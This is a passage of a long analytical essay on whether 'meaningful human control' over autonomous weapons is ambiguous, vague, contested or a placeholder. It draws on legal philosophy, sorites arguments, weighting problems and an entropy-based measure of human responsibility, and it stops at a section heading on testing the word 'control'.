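# What kind of unclarity is in the term "meaningful human control"?

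## The term and the complaint that it is vague

"Meaningful human control" is a proposed requirement that people keep a sufficient kind and degree of control over weapons and the force they apply. The phrase is used in the international debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. Many governments and campaigners support the requirement, but others object that the phrase is too vague to serve as law. A term can be unclear in several ways, and the remedy depends on which kind of unclarity the critics have found. If the term has two meanings, someone has to choose between them, whereas a threshold may help if it has no sharp boundary.

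### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on legal controls over weapons. The organisation shares its name with the treaty provision that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. In *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), Heather Roff, a researcher who later worked on the idea, credits Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, with coining the phrase.

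The paper was a reply to British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a particular type of target, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. Article 36 replied that even a fully autonomous weapon would have a person setting the parameters of its mission, and that this alone was not enough. It used "meaningful" to refer to whatever further control was needed.

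The phrase was originally meant to make policy clearer. Article 36 had warned that British policy needed more detail if it was "not to be so ambiguous as to be meaningless", and it set out some of what the phrase required. The control had to apply to individual attacks. The operator and the planners needed adequate information about the target area, why a given object was proposed as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator had to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack had to be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 left the list open, asked the government to elaborate it, and called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons.

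That gave the phrase two uses. It named a duty that states owe in every attack, and it defined a class of weapons to be banned. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, finds this double use confusing in *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). The two uses are compatible, since a ban can cover exactly those weapons with which nobody could fulfil the duty. But a phrase that describes how a commander should conduct an attack does not automatically establish which machines an engineer may lawfully build.

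Three years later Moyes and Roff set out the reasoning more fully in a briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They started from two premises. The first was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second was that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without cognitive clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They wrote that everything between these two cases was open for negotiation, and that the word "meaningful" mainly indicated that the concept still needed collective definition. Roff recalls that Moyes privately described meaningful human control as a "political concept", intended to get states to negotiate.

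### The forum and the law

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states ban or restrict particular weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In 2013 its parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, at first in informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is made up of state delegations despite its name, then took over the work and drafted elements of a possible instrument. The group works by consensus, so one state can hold up the rest. Reuters reported in March 2026 that 128 states were in the talks (Le Poidevin, 2026). By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign coalition that Article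 36 helped to found.

Any new rule would join international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing the conduct of armed conflict. Three of its principles recur in the debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to minimize incidental harm.

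None of these principles is exact. Article 36 said of proportionality that no one can explain where the tipping point lies, and that finding it takes a moral judgment. Armies and courts still apply the principle. Anyone who objects that "meaningful human control" lacks a sharp boundary therefore also needs to show why a degree of imprecision that is tolerated in related terms is unacceptable in this one.

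### What the critics object to

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, gave the complaint its best-known form. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she observed that the principle was immensely popular with states but that "there is no consensus" on what it requires. She imagined three states that all endorse it. State X requires informed human approval of each action a weapon takes, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". State Y requires only that an operator can watch the weapon and veto its actions ("on the loop"). State Z thinks the original programming gives people enough control, so they can stay "off the loop" from then on. All three could vote for the same sentence in a treaty and take on different obligations.

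The positions in the example resemble real ones. Crootof cites advocates of a ban whose view is close to State X's. She also cites a report that an American delegate at the 2014 meeting had implied something like State Z's view, that people control these weapons because people program them. The Czech Republic supported the principle but said in the same statement that it was a challenge to establish what the principle would entail. Several other states told the 2015 meeting that the concept was "too vague, subjective and unclear".

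Crootof thinks the phrase's imprecision has uses, and she does not conclude that states should drop it. She asks only that nobody read it so strictly that it undercuts distinction, proportionality and precautions. She worries that a demand for more human control could rule out a precise weapon and leave a cruder one in its place, harming both soldiers and civilians.

Merel Ekelhof, who studied how armed forces choose and strike targets, makes a similar-sounding complaint in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She borrows Crootof's phrase about support that comes at a familiar cost, but the cost she names is that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". An earlier version of the argument, a 2018 post on the humanitarian law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, shows what she means.

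A pilot in an F-16 has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. It is night, with thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, a recommended mix of weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to within range, the bomb's computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch, most likely without seeing the compound. The pilot does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis at any point.

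It can be argued either way whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control. Pressing a switch at a computer's suggestion closely resembles pressing Moyes and Roff's "fire" button, but the pilot also acts on sufficient information and anticipates a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks this may be the wrong question, because control in a modern air force is spread across many people and stages. She would instead ask how the organisation as a whole secures control over its critical decisions. Discussions of the concept usually cover only the operator and the weapon at the moment of use, and so leave out most of the people who make those decisions.

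This complaint differs from Crootof's. Crootof found nearly as many understandings of the phrase as there were writers on it, whereas Ekelhof compared the detailed specifications that states and organisations had attached to the phrase and its rivals, and found many parallels, with most disputes about marginal points. If every state agreed on one definition that required an informed operator, a conscious decision and a trained crew, the disagreement between Crootof's States X, Y and Z would be settled. But a lawyer applying that definition to Ekelhof's example of the pilot flying through cloud would still not know whether to look at the pilot, the commander or the staff who approved the target.

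Arthur Holland Michel made a third version of the complaint in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 2 April 2026. He blamed the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in Geneva. He does not object to "human" or "control", but he calls "meaningful" "too vague to be of any practical use". As evidence, he describes two ideas of control. For some people, such as those who want a total ban, a human must keep a hand directly on the trigger. For others, everyone who develops and deploys the weapon can share control, including an engineer who codes part of the targeting software, while the weapon makes individual decisions in battle.

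The evidence does not quite fit the charge of vagueness. Someone who insists on a hand on the trigger and someone who counts the engineer both answer confidently, without hesitating over a doubtful case, and their answers conflict because they mean different things by "control". Holland Michel calls the problem an "ambiguity" a few lines later. One could still defend the charge of vagueness, since he also writes of control extending "all the way out" to the wider group, as if the two ideas were ends of a single scale. In that case the parties might agree on what control is and disagree over how much of it is enough. His article leaves both readings open.

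His second complaint has little to do with clarity. The rules under discussion would require mechanisms for intervention and a responsible chain of command, but a user could have both without being obliged to use them, as with a kill-switch that no one ever touches. He proposes replacing "meaningful" with "mindful", so that control requires a user who is present, conscious and undistracted. This would rule out control by an engineer who finished work two years before the strike, since the engineer is plainly not present, but it would not settle how attentive a tired operator has to be.

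The United States objects instead to the word "control", which Holland Michel would keep while changing "meaningful". In a submission to the UN Secretary-General that Zamani quotes, the United States argued that a focus on "control" would "obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties, and that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context.

### Kinds of indeterminacy

Such different objections end up under one label partly because "vague" is itself a loose word. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott notes in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997) that people ordinarily call a statement vague when it lacks useful detail, as in "money has been withdrawn from the pension fund". That sentence leaves out who took the money and how much, but nothing in it has an unclear boundary. Philosophers use "vague" more narrowly, with "indeterminacy" as the general term for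 any case in which the meaning of an expression does not settle whether it applies.

Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, divided indeterminacy in legal language into ambiguity, vagueness and contestability in his article "Vagueness in Law and Language" (1994). Two more categories are useful in the debate over weapons. One is open texture, an idea of the philosopher Friedrich Waismann that H. L. A. Hart brought into legal theory. The other is the placeholder, which is more a way of using words than a property of them.

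- Ambiguity: a term has two or more distinct senses, or a sentence has two or more grammatical readings. A shop assistant who hears a request for a light jacket may fetch a thin one or a pale one.
- Vagueness: a term has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply even when everyone knows the facts, because no sharp line divides what it covers from what it does not. Some men are plainly bald and some plainly are not, and for a few in between, counting the hairs would not help.
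- Contestability: a term names something that people value, and they dispute its proper use without end, each side having reasons for its own reading. Two sisters both want a fair division of their mother's estate, and one means equal shares while the other means a larger share for the daughter who nursed her.
- Open texture: a term, however carefully someone defines it, may meet an unforeseen case that the definition does not settle. Parents allow an hour of television a day, and then a grandparent gives the children a tablet.
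- Placeholder: people adopt a phrase before they agree on its content and mean to fill it in later. Friends write "dinner somewhere nice" in their diaries for a Friday in March and leave the choice of restaurant until the week itself.

A single rule can have more than one of these defects, and fixing one may leave the others in place. Endicott cites an Ontario regulation under which no person may take or possess a bullfrog in certain districts "unless the tibia thereof is five centimetres or more in length". If the drafters had written "large bullfrog", the rule would have been vague. The measurement removes that problem almost completely, but the rule is still unclear about a bullfrog with one tibia above five centimetres and one below, a case that probably nobody thought of at the time. Its grammar is also ambiguous about whether the hunter or the bullfrog has to be in the district.

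Endicott treats open texture as a kind of vagueness, arguing that no one has shown that the difference matters to legal theory. It may matter more to people who draft rules. They can use a number to reduce vagueness they already know about, but they need a procedure for revising a rule that will apply to machines they can't foresee.

### Cases A, B and C

Three fictional cases make it easier to see which kind of unclarity is at work. Each has close relatives in the real debate.

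In Case A, a frigate is sailing within range of enemy missiles. Its defence system can detect, track and shoot down incoming objects by itself. The officer in charge checks that no friendly or civilian aircraft should be in the area, then switches the system to automatic mode for one sector of the sky. Twenty minutes later a missile comes over the horizon, and the system destroys it within seconds. The officer could have turned the system off at any time beforehand, but had no time to assess this target.

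Weapons of this sort are already in service. In June 2013, a British minister told Parliament that a limited number of defensive systems could operate in automatic mode, and that a person always set the parameters (Hansard, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Article 36 reports that defenders of these systems point to the operator's understanding of how the sensors work and control over where and for how long the systems run. Crootof adds that the whole value of such systems is their speed, since they may engage a threat before any human knows of it. Requiring active thought about every shot could expose the crew to needless danger.

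Case B is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A commander launches one to search a rectangle of fifteen by twenty kilometres for ninety minutes, and sets it to attack only a transmitter that matches the stored signature of an enemy air-defence radar. After the launch, nobody sees what the munition has found, confirms the target or can call the weapon back. If it finds no match in that time, it falls into the sea. This is roughly the "small technical step" of the British doctrine note. Zamani suggests that accountability is relatively easy to establish for munitions of this kind, because a human controls the activation. But the commander decided to attack a type of object within a set area and period, without knowing which radar the munition would hit or what would be next to it.

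In Case C, software sifts intercepted calls, drone video and other intelligence, and nominates people and buildings as targets. An analyst sees each nomination with a location, an image and a score, and approves or rejects it in a few seconds. The analyst approves nearly all of them. Crewed aircraft carry out the strikes, so no autonomous weapon is involved. Crootof describes a more extreme case, a poorly trained and uninformed person who pushes a button every time a red light goes on, and calls that person a "human rubber stamp" and a likely scapegoat. The analyst in Case C has some training and some information, and occasionally rejects a nomination.

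State X, the strictest of Crootof's three states, would rule out Cases A and B because nobody approves the individual shots. In Case C, a human decides before every strike, as State X requires, but the case passes only if a decision made in a few seconds can count as "informed".

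## Borderline cases: how much control is enough

Whether a decision made in a few seconds can count as "informed" is a question of degree, and Case B raises several more. The commander sent the munition to search 300 square kilometres for ninety minutes, and both figures could have been smaller or larger. If "meaningful human control" is vague in the philosophers' sense, then for some search areas and durations, even people who know every fact about the launch can't settle whether the commander kept enough control.

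### From one minute to thirty days

Philosophers usually demonstrate vagueness with a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. Mahtani (2018) gives the classic example in *Vagueness*. A million grains of sand, suitably arranged, make a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

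The same argument works on Case B, if we suppose that the munition has all the fuel it needs. At one end of a long series, a commander releases it over one square kilometre for one minute. The commander has just watched live video of that square kilometre, knows that a single enemy radar stands there, and knows that nobody else can reach it within the minute. Anyone who accepts weapons of this kind at all would accept this launch. (State X would not, but State X means something different by "control".)

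At the other end, the munition searches ten thousand square kilometres, an area about the size of Lebanon, for thirty days. By the third week the enemy may have moved a radar into a hospital car park, or the two governments may have signed a ceasefire. The commander can't find out what the munition has detected or call it back. This commander does not seem to control the attack in any meaningful way.

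Each step between the two ends adds either one minute or one square kilometre. The whole series takes 53,198 steps, and one can order them so that the first 388 lead to Case B. The argument then runs:

1. The commander has meaningful control over the munition that searches one square kilometre for one minute.
2. If a commander has meaningful control over one munition in the series, the commander also has it over the next.
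3. Therefore the commander has meaningful control over the munition that searches ten thousand square kilometres for thirty days.

The second premise is plausible because adding one minute to a search changes so little. A bus might drive up to the radar in that minute, but it might also have done so in the minute before. Anyone who rejects the premise seems to have to accept that one particular minute ends control, so that a commander has control over a search of 611 minutes, for example, but not over one of 612. Nobody could give a reason for choosing that minute over its neighbours.

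The argument also works backwards. If a commander has no meaningful control over the thirty-day search, and taking away one minute or one square kilometre never creates control, then nobody has meaningful control over the one-minute search either. So the argument can't support either an army that wants longer searches or a campaigner who wants none. It does describe a practical danger, because an army that justifies each new mission by its likeness to the last one could end up running much longer or wider searches without any single step looking objectionable.

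### What to say about the middle cases

Timothy Williamson, a British philosopher, argued in his book *Vagueness* (1994) that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover, a view called epistemicism. On this view the second premise is false, and there is a last minute at which the commander still has meaningful control. The boundary depends on how people use the words, in ways too complicated to trace, and slightly different usage would have put it at a slightly different minute. A person who guessed the right minute would therefore be right by luck and would not know that it was the right one.

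This would give a commander reason to stay well away from doubtful cases. In court, every case would have a correct answer, but near the boundary no judge could find it, and a conviction might punish an officer for crossing a line that no legal adviser could have pointed out. Requiring the prosecution to prove its case would protect most such officers.

Supervaluationists think that nothing in our use of a vague word picks out one boundary. Kit Fine worked out the view in "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975). On this view, there are many acceptable ways of making the word precise, and a sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If one acceptable way puts the limit of meaningful control at two hours and another at twelve, the sentence "this commander has meaningful control" is neither true nor false of a six-hour search. Some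 sentences about borderline cases are still true, such as "if the commander has control over a six-hour search, the commander has it over a five-hour search of the same area". An odd consequence is that "there is a last minute of control" is also true, because every way of making the word precise has some last minute of control, although it is not true of any particular minute that it is the last.

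The wording of a rule therefore matters. If a treaty punishes commanders who act without meaningful control, the commander of the six-hour search should go free, because it isn't true that control was missing. If the treaty allows a launch only when the commander has meaningful control, the same launch is not allowed. Drafters can decide how the law treats borderline cases without moving the boundary, by choosing which side must establish its claim.

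Degree theorists hold that a claim can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose that the truth of "the commander has meaningful control" falls evenly from 1 to 0 over ten thousand steps in the middle of the series. In the best-known logic of this kind, each claim of the form "if this munition, then the next" is 0.9999 true across those steps. People accept each claim because it is almost completely true, but the small losses add up until the conclusion is false. This describes well why people wrongly accept the argument, but it is less useful to a court. A court could perhaps scale compensation to the degree of control, but it has to find a defendant guilty or not guilty. A judge who decided to convict below 0.3 would need a reason for choosing 0.3 and a way to tell which launches fall below it.

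Endicott's book *Vagueness in Law* (2000) applies the puzzle to court decisions. An English statute of 1994 gave the police powers over open-air parties at night where the music was loud and prolonged enough to be likely to cause "serious distress" to people living nearby. Endicott imagines a million party organisers coming before a court in turn. The first played deafening music, each of the others played it imperceptibly more quietly than the one before, and the last played it too quietly for anyone to hear. Judges who always treated indistinguishable cases alike would have to convict everyone or acquit everyone. Real judges would start acquitting at some point, with no good reason to start with that defendant rather than the next. Endicott accepts this. In his view, the law often leaves borderline cases unsettled, but judges still have a duty to settle them, and a legal system can do so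 without abandoning the rule of law.

His answer relies on magistrates who regularly hear noise cases and whose decisions give party organisers some idea of what to expect. But few attacks in war come before a court, and the records of attacks are often secret. A vague rule about control over weapons would leave the armed forces that launched the attacks to decide most borderline cases themselves.

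### The threshold in "meaningful"

Linguists explain the source of this kind of vagueness in more detail. "Meaningful", like "tall" or "long", is a gradable adjective, because one person's control can be more meaningful than another's. Kennedy's *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* describes a common analysis in which such an adjective applies to anything that reaches a threshold on a scale, and the context sets the threshold. For example, a six-centimetre nail is long in a box of tacks but short among nails for roof timbers.

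The comparative form needs no threshold. If Kim is five millimetres taller than Lee, "Kim is taller than Lee" is true. But "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds strange, because people don't use the plain adjective to separate things that barely differ. Linguists disagree about why. Kennedy has suggested that a tall person's height must "stand out", while Delia Graff Fara has suggested that it must exceed the average by an amount that is significant given the speaker's interests. If either is right, no single step in the munition series can seem to end control, because one extra minute never stands out and never matters much for anyone's purposes. People can still say without hesitation that the 612-minute search leaves the commander less control than the 611-minute search.

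Some gradable adjectives are much less vague. A rod that is more bent than another is bent, since any bend is enough, and a rod that is less straight than another is not straight, since "straight" can mean perfectly straight. Kennedy calls these adjectives absolute. He calls "tall" and "long" relative, because the taller of two people may still be short. One test is whether the adjective goes naturally with "slightly" or "completely". "Slightly bent" and "completely straight" are normal, but "slightly long" is odd unless it means slightly too long.

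"Meaningful" seems to be relative, since "slightly meaningful control" and "completely meaningful control" both sound odd. The analyst in Case C, who rejects an occasional nomination, has more meaningful control than somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but that doesn't show that the analyst has enough. The word can also be used in an absolute way, so that any control above zero counts as meaningful. That would make the term more precise, but almost everything that worries the people who proposed it would then count as being under meaningful human control.

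A relative adjective works well in conversation if speakers know roughly what they are comparing. Kennedy describes a model by Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman in which a listener who hears "that nail is long" uses knowledge of ordinary nails to estimate the threshold. If most nails passed the threshold, the remark would be uninformative, and if hardly any did, it would probably be false, so the listener settles on a length well above average. Diplomats who hear "meaningful" don't share a similar set of examples. A delegate whose navy has relied on automatic missile defence for decades may compare a new weapon with that, while a delegate from a country without such systems may compare it with a soldier aiming a rifle. The comparison could also shift over time. If long unsupervised searches become routine, a six-hour search may start to look like unusually close control.

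### Several scales at once

The series used two scales, duration and area, but control over a weapon also depends on others. The number of engagements matters because one decision to launch may lead to one explosion or to forty. The type of target matters because a radar gives off a signal that few civilian objects share, whereas a pickup truck looks the same whoever is driving it. The ability to recall the weapon matters because it lets people correct a mistake after launch. A sorites argument can use any of these scales. Recall, for instance, can range from a radio link that always works, to one that works on half of all attempts, to no link at all.

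Control is measured on several scales, which creates a difficulty that "tall" doesn't have. Suppose two munitions attack only air-defence radars. Weapon P searches 20 square kilometres for thirty minutes and can strike once, but nobody can recall it. Weapon Q searches 300 square kilometres for six hours and can strike up to four times, but an operator can call it off at any moment. Suppose also that a panel of officers and lawyers scores each weapon from 0 to 10 on how much control it leaves to people.

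| Scale | Weapon P | Weapon Q |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 9 | 4 |
| Area | 8 | 3 |
| Number of engagements | 9 | 5 |
| Type of target | 6 | 6 |
| Power to recall | 0 | 9 |

If all five scales count equally, P averages 6.4 and Q averages 5.4, so P leaves people more control. A member of the panel might object that recall deserves half the total weight, because it is the only one of the five that helps once something has gone wrong. With the other half divided equally among the remaining four scales, P gets 4.0 and Q gets 6.75. Q ranks above P whenever recall has more than 28 percent of the weight. Both weightings are reasonable, and no further fact about the two weapons would show which is correct.

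So even the comparison "more control than" can be unsettled for weapons that differ in several ways, though it is exact for two searches that differ by a minute. All the weightings give the same ranking only if one weapon does at least as well as the other on every scale. Kennedy notes a similar doubt about words such as "healthy" and "good", and reports an argument by the linguist Timothy Grinsell that draws on voting theory. Suppose three weapons rank P, Q, R on duration, then Q, R, P on area, and R, P, Q on power to recall. If the weapon that does better on most scales wins each pair, P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. A rule requiring states to use whichever available weapon left people the most control would then not pick out any of the three.

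### Measuring the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, offer a formula for the human share in what a person and a machine do together. Their main example is an autonomous weapon. They reason that meaningful human control requires a person to have some causal responsibility for the outcome, so a measure of causal responsibility can also serve as a measure of control.

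The formula uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain in advance has an entropy of zero. For a variable X, the entropy H(X) is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the possible values, where p is the probability of each value. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for somebody who already knows Y. The human share is then

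Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action that the person and the machine finally carry out, Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's sensor readings, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The human share is 0 if the machine's variables predict Z with certainty, and 1 if they do not help predict Z at all.

In the weapon example, the machine classifies each object as a target or not, and a person makes the final choice to attack or hold fire. If Y is the machine's classification and X is the person's choice, the formula becomes

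Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. To see how this works, give Case C some numbers. The software examines 1,000 people and buildings and nominates 200 of them. The analyst approves 190 nominations, rejects 10, and never orders a strike on anything that the software passed over. The three combinations that occur have probabilities of 0.19, 0.01 and 0.80, so H(X, Y) is 0.779 bits. H(Y) is 0.722 bits. The analyst attacks 19 percent of the time, so H(X) is 0.701 bits. The human share is (0.779 − 0.722) / 0.701, or about 8 percent. An analyst who rejected 40 nominations would have a share of about 23 percent, and one who approved all 200 would have a share of zero.

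Such results depend on strong assumptions. Somebody has to know the probabilities, and they have to stay stable over time, which rules out an analyst who is still learning or getting tired. The model leaves out time pressure. To make predictions about weapons, Douer and Meyer also assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the machine is, observes something different from what the machine observes, and agrees with the machine's designers about how bad each kind of mistake is.

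Under those assumptions, the human share depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. The usual measure is sensitivity, the distance between the average target and the average non-target in standard deviations. The human share falls below 20 percent if the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero if it is more than three times. The share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, because the same information leads to the same choices. Crootof's States X and Y, which disagree about approval versus veto, could therefore get identical scores.

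Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, then tested the predictions on students. In the first experiment, 60 participants played quality inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. The task was harder for some participants than for others, and everyone worked with both a good machine and a poor one. The second experiment gave 30 students the hard version of the task and two good machines, one of which signaled a defect far more readily than the participants' own payoffs would justify.

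| Participants' sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| 1.0 | 2.3, over-ready alarm | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the predicted and measured averages was an impressive 0.98, but that only shows that the two rise and fall together. When weak inspectors had a good machine with suitable settings, the situation most like a human supervising advanced software, their share was more than three times the prediction in both experiments. They relied too much on their own judgment of the rectangle. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the good machine was 2.0, below the machine's own 2.3. Their larger share meant more mistakes, and they would have done better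 to ignore the rectangle and copy the light.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, ran a test outside the laboratory, at a cheese factory in Israel. An operator there starts a cleaning cycle whenever a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty. About once a month, the sensor on one of the thirty tanks gives a false reading, and the cleaning fluid ruins the milk. Even when the operator suspects a false reading, the tank is empty 99.8 percent of the time. Since checking is expensive, the best policy is always to act on the reading, which makes the operator's share exactly zero. Yet when the researchers described an accident of this kind to five people at the factory, the shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief and the quality manager gave similar ratings. The sample is very small, and these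 people may have been judging something else, since several complained that the operator hadn't consulted the supervisor.

A court would face a further problem, because it usually examines a single attack, and nobody can calculate an entropy from one event. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two measures that work for a single event. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares the probabilities that a rational person would reach from the machine's report alone, from their own observation alone, and from both. The second compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best available one.

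In their example, a machine's report makes it 72 percent likely that a signal is present. The person's own observation alone makes it 1 percent likely, and the two combined make it 8 percent likely. The person dismisses the report and turns out to be wrong. On the first measure, the person contributed 79 percent of the information, and on the second, the decision was entirely reasonable. Using both measures helps separate a bad decision from bad luck, a distinction courts would want to make.

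These numbers don't establish how much control is enough. Douer and Meyer ask only for "some" causal responsibility, which is the absolute reading of "meaningful", and they name no threshold above zero. The formula also doesn't help with the series of munitions. After launch, the machine alone determines whether it attacks a given object, so the commander's share is zero for both the one-minute search and the thirty-day search. One could add the commander's choice of area and duration to the model, but would then have to decide how to represent it.

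Suppose that states set a threshold anyway, at 20 percent. An analyst who rejects 40 of 200 nominations meets it, and one who rejects 10 does not. Now the army buys software that makes fewer mistakes, and a careful analyst finds only 10 nominations to reject. Fewer civilians die, but the army is in breach. It could comply again by going back to the old software or by telling the analyst to reject a fifth of the nominations at random. The threshold is exact, but it regulates the wrong thing, because the formula counts any departure from the machine's advice as a human contribution, whether or not it is sensible.

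### Setting a limit

Lawmakers can deal with a sorites series by choosing a boundary, without discovering where the vague word stops applying. A legislature sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour because drivers and police need a number, even though nobody thinks that driving becomes dangerous at 51. Similarly, a treaty could forbid munitions of the kind in Case B to search for longer than two hours. The step from 120 minutes to 121 would then make a legal difference because states had agreed that it should. The experts' draft in Geneva contains no such numerical limits.

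A limit of two hours would be partly arbitrary. States could ask how long a commander's information about civilians in an area stays reliable, and the answer might rule out both five minutes and five days. The limits in between would be about equally good, and agreeing on one would matter more than which one states chose.

The more serious problem is that a precise rule treats some cases wrongly. A two-hour limit forbids a three-hour search over empty ocean and permits a one-hour search over a crowded town. This is one reason Endicott thinks lawmakers sometimes do better with a vague standard, which requires people to think about the circumstances. Traffic law uses both precise rules and vague standards, so a driver who obeys the speed limit in thick fog may still be guilty of careless driving. A limit on search time could likewise be combined with a general duty to keep meaningful control,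 so that a commander could not defend an attack on the town just by showing that the search stayed within the limit.

Drafters who set limits on several scales also have to face the choice between Weapon P and Weapon Q. If a treaty allowed no more than two hours and also required a power of recall, it would ban both. If it allowed two hours without recall and eight hours with it, both would pass. Either version gives the scales definite weights in a text that delegates can debate, instead of leaving each army to apply its own weights.

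A critic might reply that the limit only moves the vagueness into other words. The two hours might begin when the munition leaves its launcher, when it reaches the search area or when its sensor switches on. A radar mounted on three vehicles might count as one target or three, and a radio link that fails in bad weather might or might not count as a power of recall. Endicott's bullfrog regulation gives reason to expect this, because it sets an exact measurement but does not cover legs of different lengths.

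The reply is correct, but a rule can become less vague without becoming perfectly precise. Most philosophers judge how vague a term is by its borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. Suppose that under the word "meaningful" alone, lawyers would argue about every search lasting between two hours and two days, a range of 2,760 minutes. If the treaty sets a limit of two hours but doesn't make clear when the time starts, and the munition takes ten minutes to reach its search area, they will argue about a range of ten minutes. They can remove most of that range by adding that the time runs from launch.

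This works best for things that people can count or time. They can't count or time some of what Article 36 asked for in 2013, such as adequate information about the target and its surroundings. A treaty could require the analyst in Case C to look at each nomination for at least two minutes, and a court could check the computer's records for compliance. The court would still have to decide whether the analyst had understood what was on the screen.

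## Different things meant by "control"

State X wants a person to approve every shot, so a two-hour limit on searches would not satisfy it. State Z, which counts the original programming as enough control, would consider the limit unnecessary. If these states mean different things by "control", they could agree on every number in a treaty and still disagree about which weapons it allows.

### Ambiguity, polysemy and generality

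The word "bat" is clearly ambiguous because it has two unrelated meanings, a flying mammal and a wooden club. A polysemous word has meanings that differ but are related. For example, a dog is healthy if it is in good condition, and a diet is healthy if it keeps the dog that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats polysemy as ambiguity between closely related meanings, and reports that many linguists see no principled line between the two. A merely general word has one broad meaning that leaves out some detail. For example, "uncle" covers both a mother's brother and a father's brother without having a separate meaning for each.

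The difference between a general word and an ambiguous one matters to anyone who has to apply a rule. If a school allows an uncle to collect a child, either kind of uncle may come. But if a contract requires delivery "to the bank" in a town with a river, the driver has to find out which bank the parties meant. Similarly, if "control" is general, a state could comply with a treaty through any form of control, but if the word is ambiguous, the state needs to know which kind the treaty requires.

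Zwicky and Sadock (1975), in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, collected the tests linguists use to tell ambiguity from generality. They warn that describing two situations a sentence fits doesn't show that the sentence is ambiguous. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" fits both an older sister and a younger one, but it doesn't have two meanings. Adding an adjective doesn't show ambiguity either. "She wore a sweater" has no separate white-sweater meaning just because a speaker can add "white". So the existence of phrases such as "direct control" and "indirect control" doesn't show that "control" is ambiguous.

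One of the better tests for ambiguity is to assert and deny a word of the same thing. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true if the speaker is pointing at a riverside, but "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction. Another test is to apply the word once to two things. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a bad joke because "light" has to mean both "pale" and "not heavy". "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" can mean that both men ate quickly or that both threw their food on the ground, but not that one man did the first and the other did the second.

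### Testing the word "control"

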